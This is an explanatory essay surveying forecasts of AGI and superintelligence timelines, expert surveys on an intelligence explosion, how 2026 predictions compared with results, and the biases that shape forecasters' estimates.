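The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing for AGI by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out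 general relativity.

In November, Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028, according to the news site Digg. Legg uses that term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. That standard is much easier to meet than Hassabis's test, which few physicists would pass.

None of these forecasts is about how fast AI would improve after AGI. Someone who agrees with Legg about 2028 could expect superintelligence a few months later or 20 years later.

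### How fast it might then improve

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo separately estimated the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Kokotajlo's median was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. They disagreed more about when coding would be fully automated, with Kokotajlo's median at 2029 and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

Many forecasts combine the timing and speed of AI's self-improvement in one number. Paul Christiano, who developed a widely used method of training AI from human feedback, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if development doesn't slow, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. AI would have to take over its own research soon and then improve quickly. For example, if the chance of automating the research within six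 months were 60%, the chance of then reaching superintelligence in the remaining six months would have to be about 55%. Someone who thought automation within six months was certain but rapid improvement afterwards was unlikely could give the same overall figure.

In 2025, METR published a pilot study that separated these questions better. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a small group of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) how likely AI research was to speed up enough by 2029 to fit several years of progress into one. Both groups thought this was possible but unlikely, and the superforecasters were more doubtful than the experts. The sample was too small to represent AI experts or superforecasters in general, and the answers predate the evidence from Anthropic.

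In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the largest survey to ask about an intelligence explosion. Each researcher received one of three questions on the subject. One question described the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. About 53% of those who received it thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly right.

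Another group estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimates were 20% within two years of that point and 80% within 30 years.

Many AI researchers therefore took the idea seriously, but most did not expect a very rapid effect. Their answers are only indirect evidence about AI research, because the questions covered all technology. The survey also took place before coding agents were good enough to do much research.

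The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In the same survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked when every *occupation* could become fully automatable, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart. Forecasts like these can show roughly what a profession thinks but are a poor basis for precise dates.

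### Why some researchers expect a slower rise

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, 13 years later than the AI Futures Project's date for automated AI research. The two milestones are different, since full automation could also require robots and new factories. Erdil still expects rapid progress in the near term. He thinks that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

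In September, the researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill gave more detailed reasons for doubt in an interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. All three thought that AI could plausibly make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years, according to a Chinese summary by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远*. But when Patel asked why an intelligence explosion might still not have happened by 2036, each gave a different reason.

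Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, observed that new models repeatedly impress people at first and then start to seem dull with use. This cycle could repeat many more times if models keep lacking judgement in research and engineering. He still expects AI to surpass top human experts at all computer-based mental work in three to four years.

Millidge thought AI might score very well on every benchmark and still fail to cope with the real world. A self-improving AI would also have to keep setting itself goals, pursuing them and judging the results for a long time without going off course. AI's poor results at designing tests and at real work support this concern.

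O'Neill thought progress might require a new kind of learning system that current AI isn't good enough to invent. He gave the example of the first GPT model. DeepMind was trying to develop intelligence by training AI on games, while Alec Radford at OpenAI trained a model to predict the next token in large amounts of text. O'Neill thought the idea came from human intuition and that no one could have reached it by optimising a known target.

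Recent results in mathematics weaken that objection somewhat. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, which shows that it can find ideas people have missed. But mathematicians can state a problem in advance and computers can check the proof, whereas Radford developed GPT without being given a precise problem to solve.

The three also discussed how hard it is to keep improving one model. After hundreds of small updates, a model can begin to lose skills it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning causes less of this loss but also adds less new knowledge. Millidge concluded that developers eventually have to train a new base model, which makes it harder to shorten each round of improvement. They still expected the time between new models to fall from months to weeks, then days and eventually hours.

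Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, quotes an objection from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress forecasters describe. Patel agrees that models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job. Like slow adoption, this weakness matters less inside AI companies, which can train models on their own tasks.

### What forecasters expected for 2026

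Several forecasts have now reached their target dates, and most underestimated AI progress. The table uses figures that Todd (2026) collected in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, except for the last row, which comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
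| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
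| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |

Forecasts for 2025 were more mixed. Respondents to one survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend. An older comparison, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, found that experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late.

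*AI 2027* was more aggressive than most forecasts and has done well compared with them. Its creators considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-writers, suggests treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

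The scenario at first did worse on the measure most relevant to self-improvement. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the project had predicted for that stage. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. AI improved quickly in between, but the evidence also changed, from the project's own estimates of how much AI helped researchers to METR's estimate of overall progress at one company. Such a large reversal in nine months shows how uncertain both figures are.

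The forecasters have also moved their own dates, first later and then earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that three contributors to *AI 2027* moved their dates later during 2025, towards its own more conservative forecast. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted no very large jumps in that year's progress. He had thought an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 was plausible, but GPT-5's was little more than two hours. In April 2026, however, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that companies would value more than all their human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

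Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable. But forecast dates that move by a year or more in a few months should have wide ranges, and the next measurements could move them again in either direction.

### Shared evidence and personal interests

When many people bring their forecasts forward at once, they may be reacting to the same evidence rather than reaching the same conclusion independently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many of the November revisions as responses to METR's report. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites both that report and AI's progress in mathematics to explain a change from expecting superintelligence in about a decade to expecting it by 2030. If METR overestimated the acceleration, all these forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

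Forecasts also depend on who makes them. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading conferences. They understand the technology, but most don't work inside the few companies that are automating AI research. Members of the AI Futures Project have studied automation closely, but people who expect rapid change are more likely to choose that work. Superforecasters have better general forecasting records, yet Todd found that they and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most.

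Company leaders know about unreleased models, but optimistic forecasts can help them attract investors and staff. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and judged only one correct. One of the incorrect predictions was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so these five are weak evidence about leaders' forecasts in general. In Todd's broader comparison, leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

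Having a financial interest in AI doesn't always lead people to hype it. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but, speaking as a private citizen, wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. The AI Futures Project also wants a pause, and forecasting early dates makes its case more urgent. Readers can allow for such interests by giving more weight to forecasts that, like the project's, have published methods and clear outcomes.

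Even a good technical forecaster may be poor at predicting what governments and companies will do. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* with later events. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and roughly predicted the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of the political and cultural forecasts were wrong. The November forecasts for 2027 also depend on politics, because they assume that nobody substantially slows development. A six-month pause could make them inaccurate even if all the technical estimates behind them were correct.
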